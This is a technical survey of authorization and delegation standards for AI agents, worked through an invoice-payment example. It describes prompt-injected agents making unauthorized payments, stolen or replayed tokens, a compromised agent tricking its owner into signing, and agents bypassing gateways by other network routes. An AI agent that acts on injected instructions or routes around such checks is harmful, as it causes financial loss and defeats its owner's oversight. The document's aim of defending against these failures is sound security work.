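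Shared keys persist partly because the employee who creates an agent on a hosted platform usually has no authority to set up credentials at the services it will use (Carleton, 2026). All the agents in an installation therefore end up with one credential, and a service cannot tell which agent took an action. *Workload Authorization Grant*, an exploratory draft, proposes that an administrator tell the service once to trust the platform's signing keys for that customer. Carleton works at Anthropic but wrote the draft in a personal capacity. The platform then vouches for each agent under a permanent, opaque identifier, and the service accepts agents it has never encountered, applying its own rules about what they may do.

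This would give the sub-agent a name without a new registration, but the service would have to trust the platform to name its agents honestly. The signed statement lasts only five minutes in Carleton's example, but it is still a bearer credential. When the platform retires an agent, it stops signing statements for that agent, but tokens already issued work until they expire.

A SPIFFE identifier shows which organization vouches for an agent, but not necessarily which person or department the agent works for. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), an individual draft from Huawei, proposes a credential that names both the agent and its owner, with a public key for each. The owner approves the credential by signing it. If the owner signs on the machine where the agent runs, a compromised agent may persuade the owner to sign something malicious. If one gateway signs for many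 agents, an attacker who breaks into it can forge approval for all of them. The draft also lets an automated policy act as the owner, so an owner's signature does not prove that a person reviewed what was signed.

At the working group's July meeting, one participant did not believe that all agents are workloads and asked whether a program with only a client ID and a secret would count as one. That doubt is reasonable for an agent on an employee's laptop, which may have no company system to start it and vouch for it. Another participant opposed the draft at that stage because it conflated definitions. At the June meeting, recorded in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Yaron Sheffer, who supported adoption, complained that the draft felt like a shopping list of standards and left unclear what WIMSE can do without OAuth.

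### What a thief can do with a stolen token

A short-lived credential can still be a bearer credential, which anyone who holds it can use. One of SPIFFE's formats is an example. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares bearer tokens to cash. With a sender-constrained token, the agent must also prove that it holds the right key, either when it opens the connection or in each message.

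With mutual TLS, the agent presents a certificate when it connects, whereas on an ordinary encrypted connection to a website only the server does. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the agent's certificate in the access token. When the agent calls a payment server, that server compares the fingerprint with the certificate on the connection. A thief who copies the token fails this check without the agent's private key. However, gateways and load balancers often end one encrypted connection and open another, so the payment server receives the gateway's certificate and cannot confirm the agent's.

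DPoP, the method that Fett described, puts the proof in the message, so it can pass through a gateway:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: pay.example
Authorization: DPoP eyJhbGciOiJFUzI1NiIs...
DPoP: eyJ0eXAiOiJkcG9wK2p3dCIs...
```

The last header is a statement that the agent signs afresh for each request. Decoded, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://pay.example/mcp",
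  "iat": 1796460000,
  "jti": "c81e5f07",
  "ath": "fUHyO2r2Z3DZ53EsNrWBb0..."
}
```

The proof covers the method, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the access token, but not the body of the request. This matters for MCP because every tool call goes to the same address by the same method, so a proof made for reading an invoice would also fit a payment. An attacker inside the gateway could take the token and a fresh proof and attach them to his own payment request, if the token's scopes allow payments. A server that rejects repeated numbers would stop him from reusing a proof, but not from holding back the agent's request and sending his own first.

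Signing the HTTP request can close this gap. In the WIMSE version, the agent signs the method, the path, its identity token and a digest of the body, so changing the payee or amount invalidates the signature. Kasselman and colleagues warn that the path does not include the server's name, so the name needs separate protection. The server must also reject exact copies of a request, or an attacker could make the company pay the same $420 twice.

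A thief who has only the token cannot make a call under any of these methods, provided the server checks the proof. Many tokens are signed but not encrypted, so he may still be able to read the employee's identifier and the agent's scopes. An attacker who controls the agent's machine can also sign requests with the agent's key. Keeping the key in special hardware prevents him from copying it, but he can still use it for as long as he controls the machine.

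Mutual TLS for OAuth and DPoP are finished RFCs. In early September, the WIMSE profile for signed requests was in last call, the working group's final round of comments (IETF mailing-list archive, 2026). *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Bormann, 2026) would bind OAuth tokens to keys in a similar way, but it is still an individual draft.

### Agents on the open web

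A WIMSE credential is useful only to a service that trusts the domain that issued it. Web Bot Auth is for cases where that trust doesn't exist, such as when the invoice agent checks a price on an unfamiliar supplier's public website. The agent's operator signs each request with a private key and publishes the public key at a fixed place on its own domain, where the website can fetch it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). The website learns which domain sent the request, but a valid signature is not evidence of good conduct, and anyone can register a domain.

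Use of these signatures is patchy. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some requests from Muse, its personal agent, around 12 October 2026 without announcing it, and that few requests carried a signature by the end of the month. A site can rely on a valid signature from Meta, but an unsigned request in Muse's name may still be genuine.

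One operator's signature may cover many users, so a site that blocks the operator because of one user blocks them all. In *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, Rijo (2026) reports on a partial remedy, a Hashed User ID that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent.

Signatures could also change who has access to the web. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Noble (2026) defends automated access to public information as a central benefit of an open internet. A site that admits only signed requests from operators it recognizes would favour large companies over a researcher with a home-made crawler. Web Bot Auth does not require sites to do this, but it makes the policy easier to enforce.

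An agent can also identify itself with a decentralized identifier (DID), an address that leads to a document containing its holder's public keys. Depending on the type of DID, the document may be on a website, in a shared ledger or derived from the identifier itself. By signing with a matching private key, the agent shows that it controls the DID, but a service that doesn't already know the agent can tell only that the same key-holder has returned. A verifiable credential adds a signed statement from a third party, such as a bank's statement that the DID belongs to a particular company's agent. The agent can create its own DID without anyone's permission, but it still needs a credential from an issuer that the service trusts.

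| Method | What the service has to trust | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workload identity, as in AIMS | The domain that issued the credential, and whatever checks it made first | AIMS is a working-group draft; SPIFFE is already in wide use |
| Web Bot Auth | That the domain's owner controls the key and polices its own users | Under development at the IETF, with partial use by some operators |
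| DID with a verifiable credential | The issuer of the statement, the system for looking up keys, and a way to learn of withdrawn statements | General W3C standards exist; versions for agents are proposals |

W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) lists one of those proposals, MCPI, on a community group's agenda. MCPI is an identity and delegation scheme for MCP. The web and workload efforts are also diverging. Sheffer told the July meeting that the WIMSE signature draft is not aligned with Web Bot Auth, although both sign HTTP requests. An agent that works inside a company and on the open web may therefore have to sign requests in two formats.

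### Is the caller's identity needed?

Flanagan argues that knowing what software is making a request does very little to help a service decide whether to allow it. In the earlier example of twenty injected payments of $499, the payment server could identify the agent, its operator and its principal with certainty, and the company would still lose $9,980. AIMS partly accepts this, since it has each service consider the token's other contents and the service's own rules as well as the identities of the agent and its user.

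A service may also be able to grant permission without knowing who is calling. Suppose the manager signs a one-time order to pay $420 to one supplier for invoice INV-1042. The payment server can carry it out whoever presents it, because the order fixes where the money goes and a thief could only use it to pay the company's bill. Such an order is close to Hardy's capabilities. An order to read the company's invoices would benefit whoever held it, so the server would need proof that the right agent is presenting it.

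Identity is more useful once something has gone wrong. If forty agents share one API key and one of them misbehaves, the service has to cut off all forty or none. If each agent has its own identifier, the service can stop only the one that misbehaved. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, but for liability the operator and the principal matter more than the agent instance, which has no money to pay damages and may no longer exist.

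NIST, the US standards agency, wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It wants this especially in sectors such as finance, where nobody should be able to deny a transaction later. In its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST still asks what information such an identity should contain. Binding the agent to its user makes sense for payments, but a website that only shows prices doesn't need it.

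### What identifiers reveal about users

Flanagan's main worry is that services could learn a great deal about a person by linking her agent's activities. A browsing history might show that she visited several airlines' websites, while her agent's requests might reveal that she needed a flight that suited a medical condition, cost less than a certain amount and got her to a job interview without her employer finding out. No single service needs all of this information, but services that receive the same identifier could piece it together.

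The risk of someone being tracked through an agent's identifier is small for a company's invoice agent and larger for a personal one. AIMS gives each agent a single, stable identifier, so if a person uses the same agent for everything, that identifier effectively identifies the person. Carleton's opaque identifiers hide the agent's name, but they never change, so two services could still match them by comparing records. Services could also match a Hashed User ID if every site received the same value.

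Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived tokens that only one service accepts and that contain few personal details. Where a service needs even less information, they prefer a token that is meaningless by itself, which the service asks the authorization server to interpret. This hides the details from thieves and intermediaries, but the authorization server can see when each service checks a token. An authorization server could also give each service a different identifier for the same agent, so that services can't recognize a shared agent by comparing identifiers.

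Selective disclosure lets the holder of a credential reveal some of its contents and withhold the rest. For instance, an agent could prove that it acts for a registered business without naming the business. An IETF group that Flanagan co-chairs is working on selective disclosure (Flanagan, 2026, *SPICE*). The agent would need a newly signed copy of the credential for each service, because services could recognize a reused copy by the issuer's signature.

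These measures make it harder to investigate an incident. AIMS calls for stable identifiers so that auditors can follow a task from one service to the next. If each service sees a different identifier, somebody must keep a list that connects them, and that list would reveal as much about the user as a single identifier does. No choice of identifier can hide what the agent must disclose to do its job, such as the medical condition that the airline has to accommodate.

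## How can a person's authority pass through several agents without growing?

Suppose the manager allows the invoice agent to pay listed suppliers up to $500 per invoice. The agent finds that invoice 17, for $120, is due, and hands the payment to a sub-agent. The sub-agent needs permission only to pay that invoice once. If it receives all of the invoice agent's permissions, an injected instruction that reaches it can trigger any payment the invoice agent could have made. Each additional agent that receives those permissions adds another place where this can happen.

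### Acting as the user or for the user

The simplest way to pass on authority is to pass on the token. The invoice agent gives the sub-agent the token it received after the manager's approval, which might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "manager-0194",
  "aud": "https://pay.example/mcp",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1796463600
}
```

This is impersonation. Nothing in the token shows that a sub-agent is using it, so the payment server records the manager as the source of the payment.

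With delegation, the token identifies both the manager and the agent acting for her:

```json
{
  "sub": "manager-0194",
  "aud": "https://pay.example/mcp",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1796463600,
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-subagent-3",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The `act` (actor) field comes from RFC 8693, the IETF standard for token exchange. An agent sends the authorization server the token it received and its own credential, and gets back a new token. The inner `act` shows that the invoice agent passed the task on. Under the standard, that inner entry is only background information, and services base their decisions on the manager and the current actor.

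Token exchange can record every agent in nested `act` fields, although the record is only as reliable as the authorization server that writes it. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) therefore goes too far when it objects that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, describes the gap more exactly. An arbitrary receiving service can't verify from a token with nested `act` fields that each hop narrowed the authority, or that the principal stayed the same throughout. In the example above, the authority did not narrow, because the sub-agent's token has the same `payments:create` scope as the manager's.

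### Fitting each grant inside the one before

Security engineers call the narrowing of authority at each hop attenuation. If a grant is the set of payments it permits, the invoice case has two:

- G₁ = payments to a listed supplier of at most $500
- G₂ = the payment of $120 to the supplier that sent invoice 17

G₂ must be a subset of G₁, which is true here if the supplier is on the list. Scopes are a poor fit for this rule because they are only labels. The names `payments:create` and `payments:invoice-17` don't show whether one scope contains the other, so some party has to know what both mean and compare them.

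Under token exchange, the authorization server makes this comparison. An agent can't alter an issued token, so each hop requires another call to that server. The payment server receives only the final token and has to trust that the authorization server made the comparison.

Transaction tokens, another OAuth proposal, carry the original user's identity through a chain of services within one organization. A version for agents adds fields for the agent and its principal. According to Prakash, this version has no rule for narrowing authority, so the last service in the chain receives as much as the first.

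Macaroons, a token design from 2014, let whoever holds a token narrow it without asking anyone. They rely on a keyed fingerprint called an HMAC, which nobody can compute without the key or run backwards to find it. The payment server starts with a secret key K, and each new condition uses the previous fingerprint as its key:

```text
t0 = HMAC(K,  "token 8841")
t1 = HMAC(t0, "listed supplier, at most $500")
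t2 = HMAC(t1, "invoice 17, $120")
```

The invoice agent holds t1, so it can add a condition and compute t2. The sub-agent receives the text of the conditions and t2. It can add more conditions, but it can't remove the last one, because that would require t1. The payment server recomputes the sequence from K and checks that the payment meets every condition. However, any service that can verify a macaroon must have K, so it can also forge one.

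Biscuit, a newer format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. Each holder adds a signed block of conditions, and any service with the issuer's public key can verify the whole chain. A payment must satisfy the conditions in every block, so nobody has to compare G₂ with G₁. If the sub-agent's block allowed payments of $900, the $500 limit in the earlier block would still apply.

| Method | Who narrows the authority | Who can verify the narrowing |
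|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The authorization server | The authorization server; other services have to trust it |
| Transaction tokens | Nobody, in the version for agents as Prakash describes it | Not applicable |
| Macaroons | Any holder | Services that have the secret key |
| Biscuit | Any holder | Any service that has the issuer's public key |

None of these methods can enforce the word "once" on its own. Two identical requests to pay invoice 17 both satisfy every condition, so the payment server has to record that it has already accepted one. Limiting a total also requires a running count, because the subset rule limits each branch of a chain but not the sum of the branches. The invoice agent could spread the twenty $499 payments from the earlier example over twenty sub-agents, and every grant would still be a proper subset of G₁.

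### How AIP performed in tests

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), Prakash's research design, builds on Biscuit. It adds a way to look up an agent's public key and a header for sending the token with an MCP call. The following chain applies its structure to the invoice case, in plain words instead of its policy language:

```text
Block 0, signed by the company
  to: invoice agent
  allow: pay listed suppliers, at most $500
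  further delegations: at most 2
Block 1, signed by the invoice agent
  to: payment sub-agent
  allow: pay invoice 17, at most $120
  reason: "invoice 17 is due today"
```

Each agent must give a reason when it delegates, and the first block limits the number of delegations. AIP's simplest set of rules covers the tools the agent may use, a budget, the depth of the chain and an expiry time. Restricting the payee or invoice would require one of AIP's more expressive sets.

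Prakash implemented AIP in Python and Rust and ran six attacks against it, 100 times each. The attacks were calling a tool outside the agent's grant, delegating more often than the chain allowed, presenting an expired token, leaving the reason empty, signing a token with the wrong key, and altering a token after it was signed. AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six attacks, and a system with no signatures stopped none.

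The perfect score mainly shows that AIP's code enforces its own rules, because the runs repeated six fixed violations of those rules. Only AIP stopped the attacks with a missing reason and excess delegation, because ordinary tokens had no field to check in either case. An agent can pass the check for a reason by writing any reason. None of the attacks had a misled agent use permissions it legitimately held, which Prakash places outside the design's scope. The tests also did not compare AIP with a full OAuth system, which he lists as future work.

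The speed measurements are more informative. On one computer, AIP added about 0.2 milliseconds to a tool call over a local connection. In ten runs of a task that one agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a total of about 2.7 seconds. Each delegation made the token 340 to 380 bytes longer. The time needed to check signatures is therefore no reason to avoid such chains, though these tests involved no real network.

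AIP doesn't enforce a limit on total spending. Each token states a maximum budget, but the service that verifies the token doesn't track what the agent has already spent. Prakash leaves that tracking to the software that runs the agents. The token alone also can't stop someone from replaying it before it expires, so the payment server must keep a record that invoice 17 has been paid to avoid paying it twice.

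### Approving one exact payment

Another approach is to state the details of the transaction when asking for permission. Rich authorization requests, an OAuth extension published as RFC 9396, let a client send structured data where a scope would be too vague:

```json
{
  "type": "invoice_payment",
  "actions": ["pay"],
  "invoice": "17",
  "payee": "Northside Paper",
  "amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "120.00" }
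}
```

The authorization server can show these details to the manager and include them in the token, and the payment server can compare them with the call it receives. But the standard lets whoever defines the type choose most of the fields, so the client and the server must agree on them beforehand. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) argues that this works within one service but becomes unmanageable across many. Payments are probably an easier case than most, because companies and banks already agree on what a payee and an amount are. An instruction such as "Tidy up the customer records" would be much harder to put into fields.

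Payment mandates apply the same idea to purchases. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), as first published in September 2025, a mandate is a signed statement of what the user has authorized. One kind covers a particular basket at a particular price and resembles the sub-agent's grant for invoice 17. Another covers purchases made while the user is away and sets conditions, such as a maximum price. This kind is closer to the invoice agent's standing permission and leaves the agent similar room for error.

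*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from ChainIT, which sells identity and payment software, describes how to tie an approval to a single transaction. The system computes a short fingerprint, called a digest, from the payer, payee, destination account, amount, currency and other details. A manager approves that digest, and the system issues a credential that works once. If an agent changes the destination account after the approval, the digest no longer matches and the payment fails.

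The ChainIT design also enforces limits on total spending by reserving the money before it issues the credential. Suppose $500 of the week's budget remains and two sub-agents each request $300 at the same moment. A system that only reads the balance could approve both. With a reservation, the first request reduces the available amount to $200, so the second fails. However, this requires a central service to be running whenever an agent pays, a dependency that a self-contained Biscuit chain was meant to avoid.

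An attacker can destroy the manager's single-use approval if the payment server marks it as used before finishing its checks. The attacker submits a nearly correct payment, which the server refuses after the approval has been used up. Reece therefore requires that a refusal never use up an approval. A valid digest also doesn't prove that the manager read or understood what was on her screen, so if she approves a convincing fake invoice, the server will pay it.

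### Two proposals called AAuth

*Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) distinguishes two unrelated proposals for authorizing agents that are both named AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other is a new protocol that has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity.

The OAuth extension is for people who reach an agent by phone or text message. A customer who calls a company's AI agent about her account, for example, can't log in through a browser during the call. Companies have therefore traditionally given such systems access to every customer's data and trusted them to look up the right customer. Rosenberg and White (2025) warn in *AAuth* that a language model might supply the wrong customer's identity, or that a caller might trick it into doing so.

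In their design, the agent collects personal details, such as a name, a date of birth and the last four digits of a social security number, and sends them to the authorization server. If the combination matches a customer, the server issues a token for that customer only. If the model turns 3 April into 4 March, the combination will probably match nobody and the request will fail. This protection depends on valid combinations being rare. It is weaker for famous people, whose birthdays may appear in the model's training data, and it doesn't stop a caller who has stolen somebody's details.

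For more sensitive actions, the authorization server asks a human to approve and shows that person the scopes and a reason written by the agent. White (2025) proposed this step in an earlier draft, *AAuth*. Rosenberg and White's combined draft never specified the request that would carry the personal details, and it expired in April 2026.

Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, proposes a much larger design called AAuth, in which every agent has its own key and signs every request. The manager has a person server, which represents her and decides what her agents may do. When the invoice agent tries to make a payment, the payment server gives it a signed statement of the access the payment requires. The agent sends this statement to the person server, which may consult the manager. The person server then issues a token tied to the agent's key, or obtains one from an access server that the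 payment company runs.

A sub-agent gets its own identifier and key, but its parent must request tokens for it and can refuse or narrow the sub-agent's requests. Sub-agents can't create further sub-agents. The person server records which agent is the parent, but the payment server doesn't receive that information.

Hardt rejects the subset rule for calls that pass from one service to another. In his example, a flight-booking service charges a customer's card through a payment processor, which neither the customer nor her agent could do directly. Similarly, the payment server in the invoice case can send instructions to the bank that the invoice agent can't. A literal comparison of scopes would block both the card charge and the bank instructions.

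However, the payment server's access to the bank comes from its own agreement with the bank, not from the manager. Like Hardy's compiler, it has two sources of authority, so it could use its access to the bank for something the manager never allowed. A subset rule about effects would still work, for example by requiring the bank transfer to pay invoice 17 and no more than $120. Hardt instead has the person server evaluate each hop, which is more flexible but makes the limit depend on that server's decisions.

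### When a token records a purpose

That judgement may rest on a mission, a plain-language description of the task that the person server approves, after consulting the manager if necessary. For the invoice agent it might be:

```json
{
  "agent": "aauth:invoice-agent@company.example",
  "approved_at": "2026-12-04T09:00:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-04T17:00:00Z",
  "description": "Pay this week's invoices from listed
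    suppliers. Nothing above $500.",
  "approved_resources": ["https://pay.example"]
}
```

The person server computes a hash of this text and puts the hash in the tokens it issues for the mission, so nobody can later substitute a different text. When the agent asks for access, the person server compares the request with the mission and a log of the agent's earlier requests.

One objection is that recording a purpose is not the same as authorizing an action. The payment server receives the hash but not the text, so it can't enforce the mission's $500 limit on each payment, and the scope `payments:create` has no limit of its own. The person server makes its check when it issues the token, which can last up to an hour. During that hour, the agent could make all twenty of the injected $499 payments without another check, unless the payment server requires a new token for each one.

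The agent's permissions can also grow after the manager approves the mission. The list of approved resources records what she agreed to at the start, and the agent may request access to others. The agent can also submit an update that broadens the task, and the person server may accept it without asking her. The original hash stays the same, so an auditor has to read the updates as well to learn what the agent was allowed to do.

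Hardt's view of missions seems to have shifted. In April, *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026) described a mission as something that "guides and authorizes" an agent's work. His September draft treats it as an extra restriction on top of scopes and the services' own policies. He argues that fixed rules can't settle whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip, and that only the person server has enough context to decide. That is a good argument for the extra check, but it doesn't justify leaving a precise limit like $500 in the mission's text when the payment server could enforce it.

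A series of outside blog posts discussed this change. *Mission Architecture on AAuth* argued that agents need a record of their authority that outlasts any single token. After missions entered the protocol, *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer* withdrew part of the criticism. *Mission-Bound AAuth* then proposed attaching an explicit set of permissions to each mission, so that its enforceable limits would match its stated purpose more closely.

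### Crossing into another organization

Suppose the company hires a bookkeeping firm, and the firm's agent takes over paying invoice 17. The payment server has to check a grant that started at the company and passed through a firm the server may never have dealt with. Reece finds that no widely deployed mechanism lets a service check such a grant locally while also supporting revocation and a combined audit trail. His draft lists ten requirements for such a mechanism but doesn't choose a design.

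Part of the difficulty is trusting an unfamiliar organization. The payment server can fetch the firm's public key automatically, but the key doesn't prove that its owner is the real bookkeeping firm. Somebody has to verify that at first contact. After that, the firm can sign each new key with the old one, so the payment server can accept the new key without repeating the check.

The bookkeeping firm also has many clients, so if the payment server checks only that the firm's agent may pay invoices, someone could trick the agent into paying one client's bill from another client's account. If the agent instead inherits all of the manager's permissions, an attacker who compromises the agent gains them too. Reece requires two separate checks, one on the agent's authority and one on the manager's right to use the account. Ibrahim and Li propose a similar combination within existing access systems,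 where an agent's request must satisfy both the ordinary rules and the limits of its delegation. They support the design with formal proofs and measure its performance on large synthetic sets of access rules.

Even a perfect chain of grants can't limit an agent that can act without it. If the manager once gave the bookkeeping agent her bank password, the agent can make payments without presenting any grant. Reece states that his requirements assume no such route exists. This assumption is the reference monitor's second condition, which here has to hold in several companies at once.

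Hardt's AAuth handles organizational boundaries by sending each new hop back to the manager's person server. That server gives every service a different identifier for her, to make her harder to track. But the design exposes every service involved to the person server, and no agent can get a new token while that server is offline. Under Reece's draft, by contrast, a decision should not require contacting the organization where the authority began, partly so that the organization doesn't learn where its agents are active.

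### Withdrawing authority midway

Suppose the sub-agent receives its token at 9:00 and the manager cancels the task at 9:10. The payment server isn't notified, so the token keeps working until it expires, as with the dismissed employee's agent. AIP allows this and relies on tokens expiring in less than an hour. Its identity documents can point to a list of revoked keys, but neither of Prakash's implementations checks one, so the sub-agent could still pay at 9:50.

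In Hardt's protocol, the person server sends a revocation notice to each service for which it issued a token. It also looks up the tokens that later agents obtained using the revoked one and should revoke those too. But a service that is unreachable or doesn't support revocation keeps accepting the token until it expires, which can take an hour. For services that accept an agent's identity alone, the recommended limit is 24 hours.

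Ibrahim and Li treat delegation as a relation that the system looks up at each request. Once the manager deletes that relation, the next check fails, no matter how many agents are between her and the payment. This cuts off authority the fastest of the three approaches, but each request needs a live lookup. As a compromise, Reece proposes that services keep a local copy of the revocation list and refuse requests if the copy is too old. A payment server might accept a five-minute-old list for a $120 bill but require a fresh one for a large transfer.

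Revocation can't undo what has already happened. If the sub-agent sent the payment at 9:09 and lost its connection, the manager may not know whether the money left the account. Reece's draft forbids using the same approval to try again without finding out what happened to the first attempt, because the company might pay twice.

### Is extending OAuth enough?

*Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds fundamental mismatches between OAuth and what agents need. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing extensions can be combined to cover identity across domains, evidence of consent and delegation over several hops. The IETF's OAuth group has already adopted one building block for crossing domains, the identity-assertion grant described earlier (Parecki, 2025). But the group seems undecided,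 as Flanagan reports that its September 2026 meetings examined whether some of OAuth's long-standing assumptions still hold.

Hardt argues for starting again, using MCP as his main example. He complains that an MCP client gets a different identifier at each authorization server and that anyone who steals its tokens can use them. Both complaints are partly out of date. In MCP's July revision, the preferred identifiers are ones a client can use everywhere, and DPoP can tie an OAuth token to a key. His stronger point is about approvals that arise deep in a chain. AAuth defines how a bank's request for the manager to confirm a transfer passes from the payment server back to the invoice agent and then to her. MCP's step-up process covers only the agent and the server it calls directly.

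Extending OAuth looks sufficient for a company whose agents and services share an authorization server. Token exchange can identify the sub-agent, a rich authorization request can limit it to $120 for invoice 17, and the payment server can count payments against that limit. A new kind of token is easier to justify when a service has to check a delegation chain from an unknown party without contacting another server, because the holder of an OAuth token can't narrow it. Even that may not require replacing OAuth. Prakash regards the two as complementary, with OAuth authenticating the connection to an MCP server and AIP's token, in a separate header, showing how the authority was delegated.

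## Where can a call be stopped before it runs?

Tokens and delegation chains specify the limits on what an agent may do, but some component has to check each call against those limits before money moves. In security engineering, a policy decision point decides whether to allow the call, and a policy enforcement point carries out that decision. An invoice payment passes through four places where a company or service could enforce a decision.

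| Place | What it can take into account | How a payment could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Client application | The manager's request, the conversation and the invoice's text | Another program sends the call with the same token |
| Gateway | The caller's token, the tool's name and, if it reads them, the arguments | The agent has a network route to the payment server that avoids the gateway |
| Payment server | The arguments, the supplier list and its own record of paid invoices | The agent has the bank password or a token that the bank accepts |
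| Bank | The two accounts, the amount and the account's own limits | The money leaves from an account at another bank |

Only the client can compare the payment with the email that prompted it, but the payment company, which runs the payment server, has no reason to trust the client. The bank checks every transfer from the account but has no information about the invoice. The agent's owner can set the $500 limit on the payment server only if the payment company's product has such a setting. However, the owner controls its own gateway, and one gateway can apply the same rule to twenty servers.

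Baran (2026), in *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy*, warns that a proxy can authorize only the calls that pass through it. Baran, writing for Cerbos, which sells authorization software, recommends controlling the agent's outgoing network traffic as well. He also cites the Coalition for Secure AI's principle that services should check authority at every hop and at the final resource.

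### One payment through agentgateway

Agentgateway is an open-source gateway hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation. Web gateways usually decide whether to allow a request by checking its address and headers. Jausovec (2026), in *7 practical MCP policies with agentgateway*, explains that this isn't enough for MCP, because requests to read an invoice and to pay one go to the same address. MCP's July revision repeats the tool's name in a header, but the payee and amount are only in the body, so a gateway that limits payments has to parse the body.

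Based on the order of checks in agentgateway's *About MCP guardrails*, the $420 payment would go through these steps:

1. Agentgateway validates the agent's token and refuses the call if the token is missing or invalid.
2. It sends the call's arguments to a policy service that the company runs. Agentgateway calls this kind of check a guardrail.
3. The policy service allows, changes or refuses the call. If it refuses, agentgateway returns an error to the agent and never contacts the payment server.
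4. Agentgateway applies its own authorization rules, which cover the caller and the tool's name.
5. It obtains a separate token for the payment server and forwards the call.
6. It can inspect or edit the result before the agent receives it.

The relevant part of the configuration might be:

```yaml
mcpAuthorization:
  rules:
    - require: 'jwt.sub == "manager-0194"'
    - allow: 'mcp.tool.name == "get_invoice"'
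    - allow: 'mcp.tool.name == "pay_invoice"'
mcpGuardrails:
  processors:
    - kind: remote
      host: localhost:9001
      failureMode: failClosed
      methods:
        tools/call: request
```

According to agentgateway's *MCP authorization*, the authorization rules can't use a call's arguments, because these become available only after the call, for logging. The rules above can therefore allow `pay_invoice` but can't enforce the $500 limit, which has to go in the policy service. The setting `failClosed` makes agentgateway refuse the call if it can't reach that service.

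Agentgateway refuses a call if any `deny` rule matches or any `require` rule fails. If the configuration has `allow` rules, at least one must match. If there are no rules, every call goes through. If there are only `deny` rules, any call they don't match goes through. If the payment server added a `pay_batch` tool, the configuration above would refuse calls to it, while a list of forbidden tools would let them through.

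Agentgateway also removes forbidden tools from the list the agent receives, so the model is less likely to plan to use them. Baran stresses that hiding a tool doesn't block calls to it, because an agent can still call a tool that was never on its list. Agentgateway therefore checks again when the call arrives.

MCP forbids forwarding the agent's own token, so in step 5 agentgateway can exchange it for a new one. In the worked example in agentgateway's *OAuth token exchange*, the new token identifies the user, names the upstream service as its audience and lasts five minutes. It lists the gateway as the client, in place of the application that made the original request. The token includes the agent's identity only if an operator configures where the gateway should find it. Otherwise it identifies the manager and the gateway to the payment server, but not the invoice agent. *Protocols Are Converging.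 Identity Is Not* (Trent, 2026) recommends recording both the user and the agent, because investigators will ask who acted and on whose authority.

### A common way to ask for a decision

The policy service in step 2 is a policy decision point. Different products have traditionally expected different questions. According to Curity's *OpenID Authorization Exchange (AuthZEN)*, an enforcement point built for Open Policy Agent, a popular policy engine, can't query a decision point that uses the older XACML standard. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group therefore wrote the Authorization API, which became final in January 2026. An enforcement point could use it to ask about the $420 payment like this:

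```json
{
  "subject": {"type": "user", "id": "manager-0194"},
  "action": {"name": "pay_invoice"},
  "resource": {"type": "supplier", "id": "northside-paper"},
  "context": {
    "agent": "invoice-agent",
    "account": "acct-4471",
    "cents": 42000
  }
}
```

The answer contains a decision, either true or false. Olivier, who co-chairs the working group, emphasizes that the standard covers only this exchange. It does not prescribe a policy language or a source for the decision point's facts. In the invoice case, the supplier's true account number has to come from the company's records, because anything in the call may have come from a fraudulent invoice.

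Someone also has to translate an MCP call into those four fields. COAZ ("Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN") is a draft method for doing so. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposes that the tool server publish a mapping with each tool. For example, the mapping might use the supplier number in a call to identify the resource. In the paper's worked example, the user is the subject and the agent appears in the context.

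In March, *Updated COAZ proposal* (Auto De Medeiros, 2026) noted that the proposal covered only tool calls and lacked the standard action names and resource types that some members wanted. A new version on 31 July split COAZ into a general framework and an MCP binding. *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) explains that the binding includes a default mapping for every MCP method. The framework and the binding are both still drafts.

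A dishonest tool server could publish a mapping that omits the amount, but a policy that requires an amount would then refuse the call. According to Baran, the binding treats what a server declares as untrusted input, which a policy must not rely on to grant access.

### Three calls and one policy

Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon, and Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, are two common ways to write the rules. In Cedar, with invented names, the invoice agent's policy could be:

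```text
permit (
  principal == User::"manager-0194",
  action == Action::"pay_invoice",
  resource is Supplier
)
when {
  context.agent == "invoice-agent" &&
  resource.approved &&
  context.account == resource.account &&
  context.cents <= 50000
};
```

Cedar refuses anything that no rule permits. The values `resource.approved` and `resource.account` come from the company's supplier records, while `context.account` is the account number in the call. Three calls would fare as follows:

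| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $420 to Northside Paper, at the account on file | Allow | Every condition holds |
| $900 to Northside Paper, at the account on file | Refuse | The amount exceeds 50,000 cents |
| $450 to Northside Paper, at a new account given in the invoice | Refuse, but a manager may approve | The account differs from the one on file |

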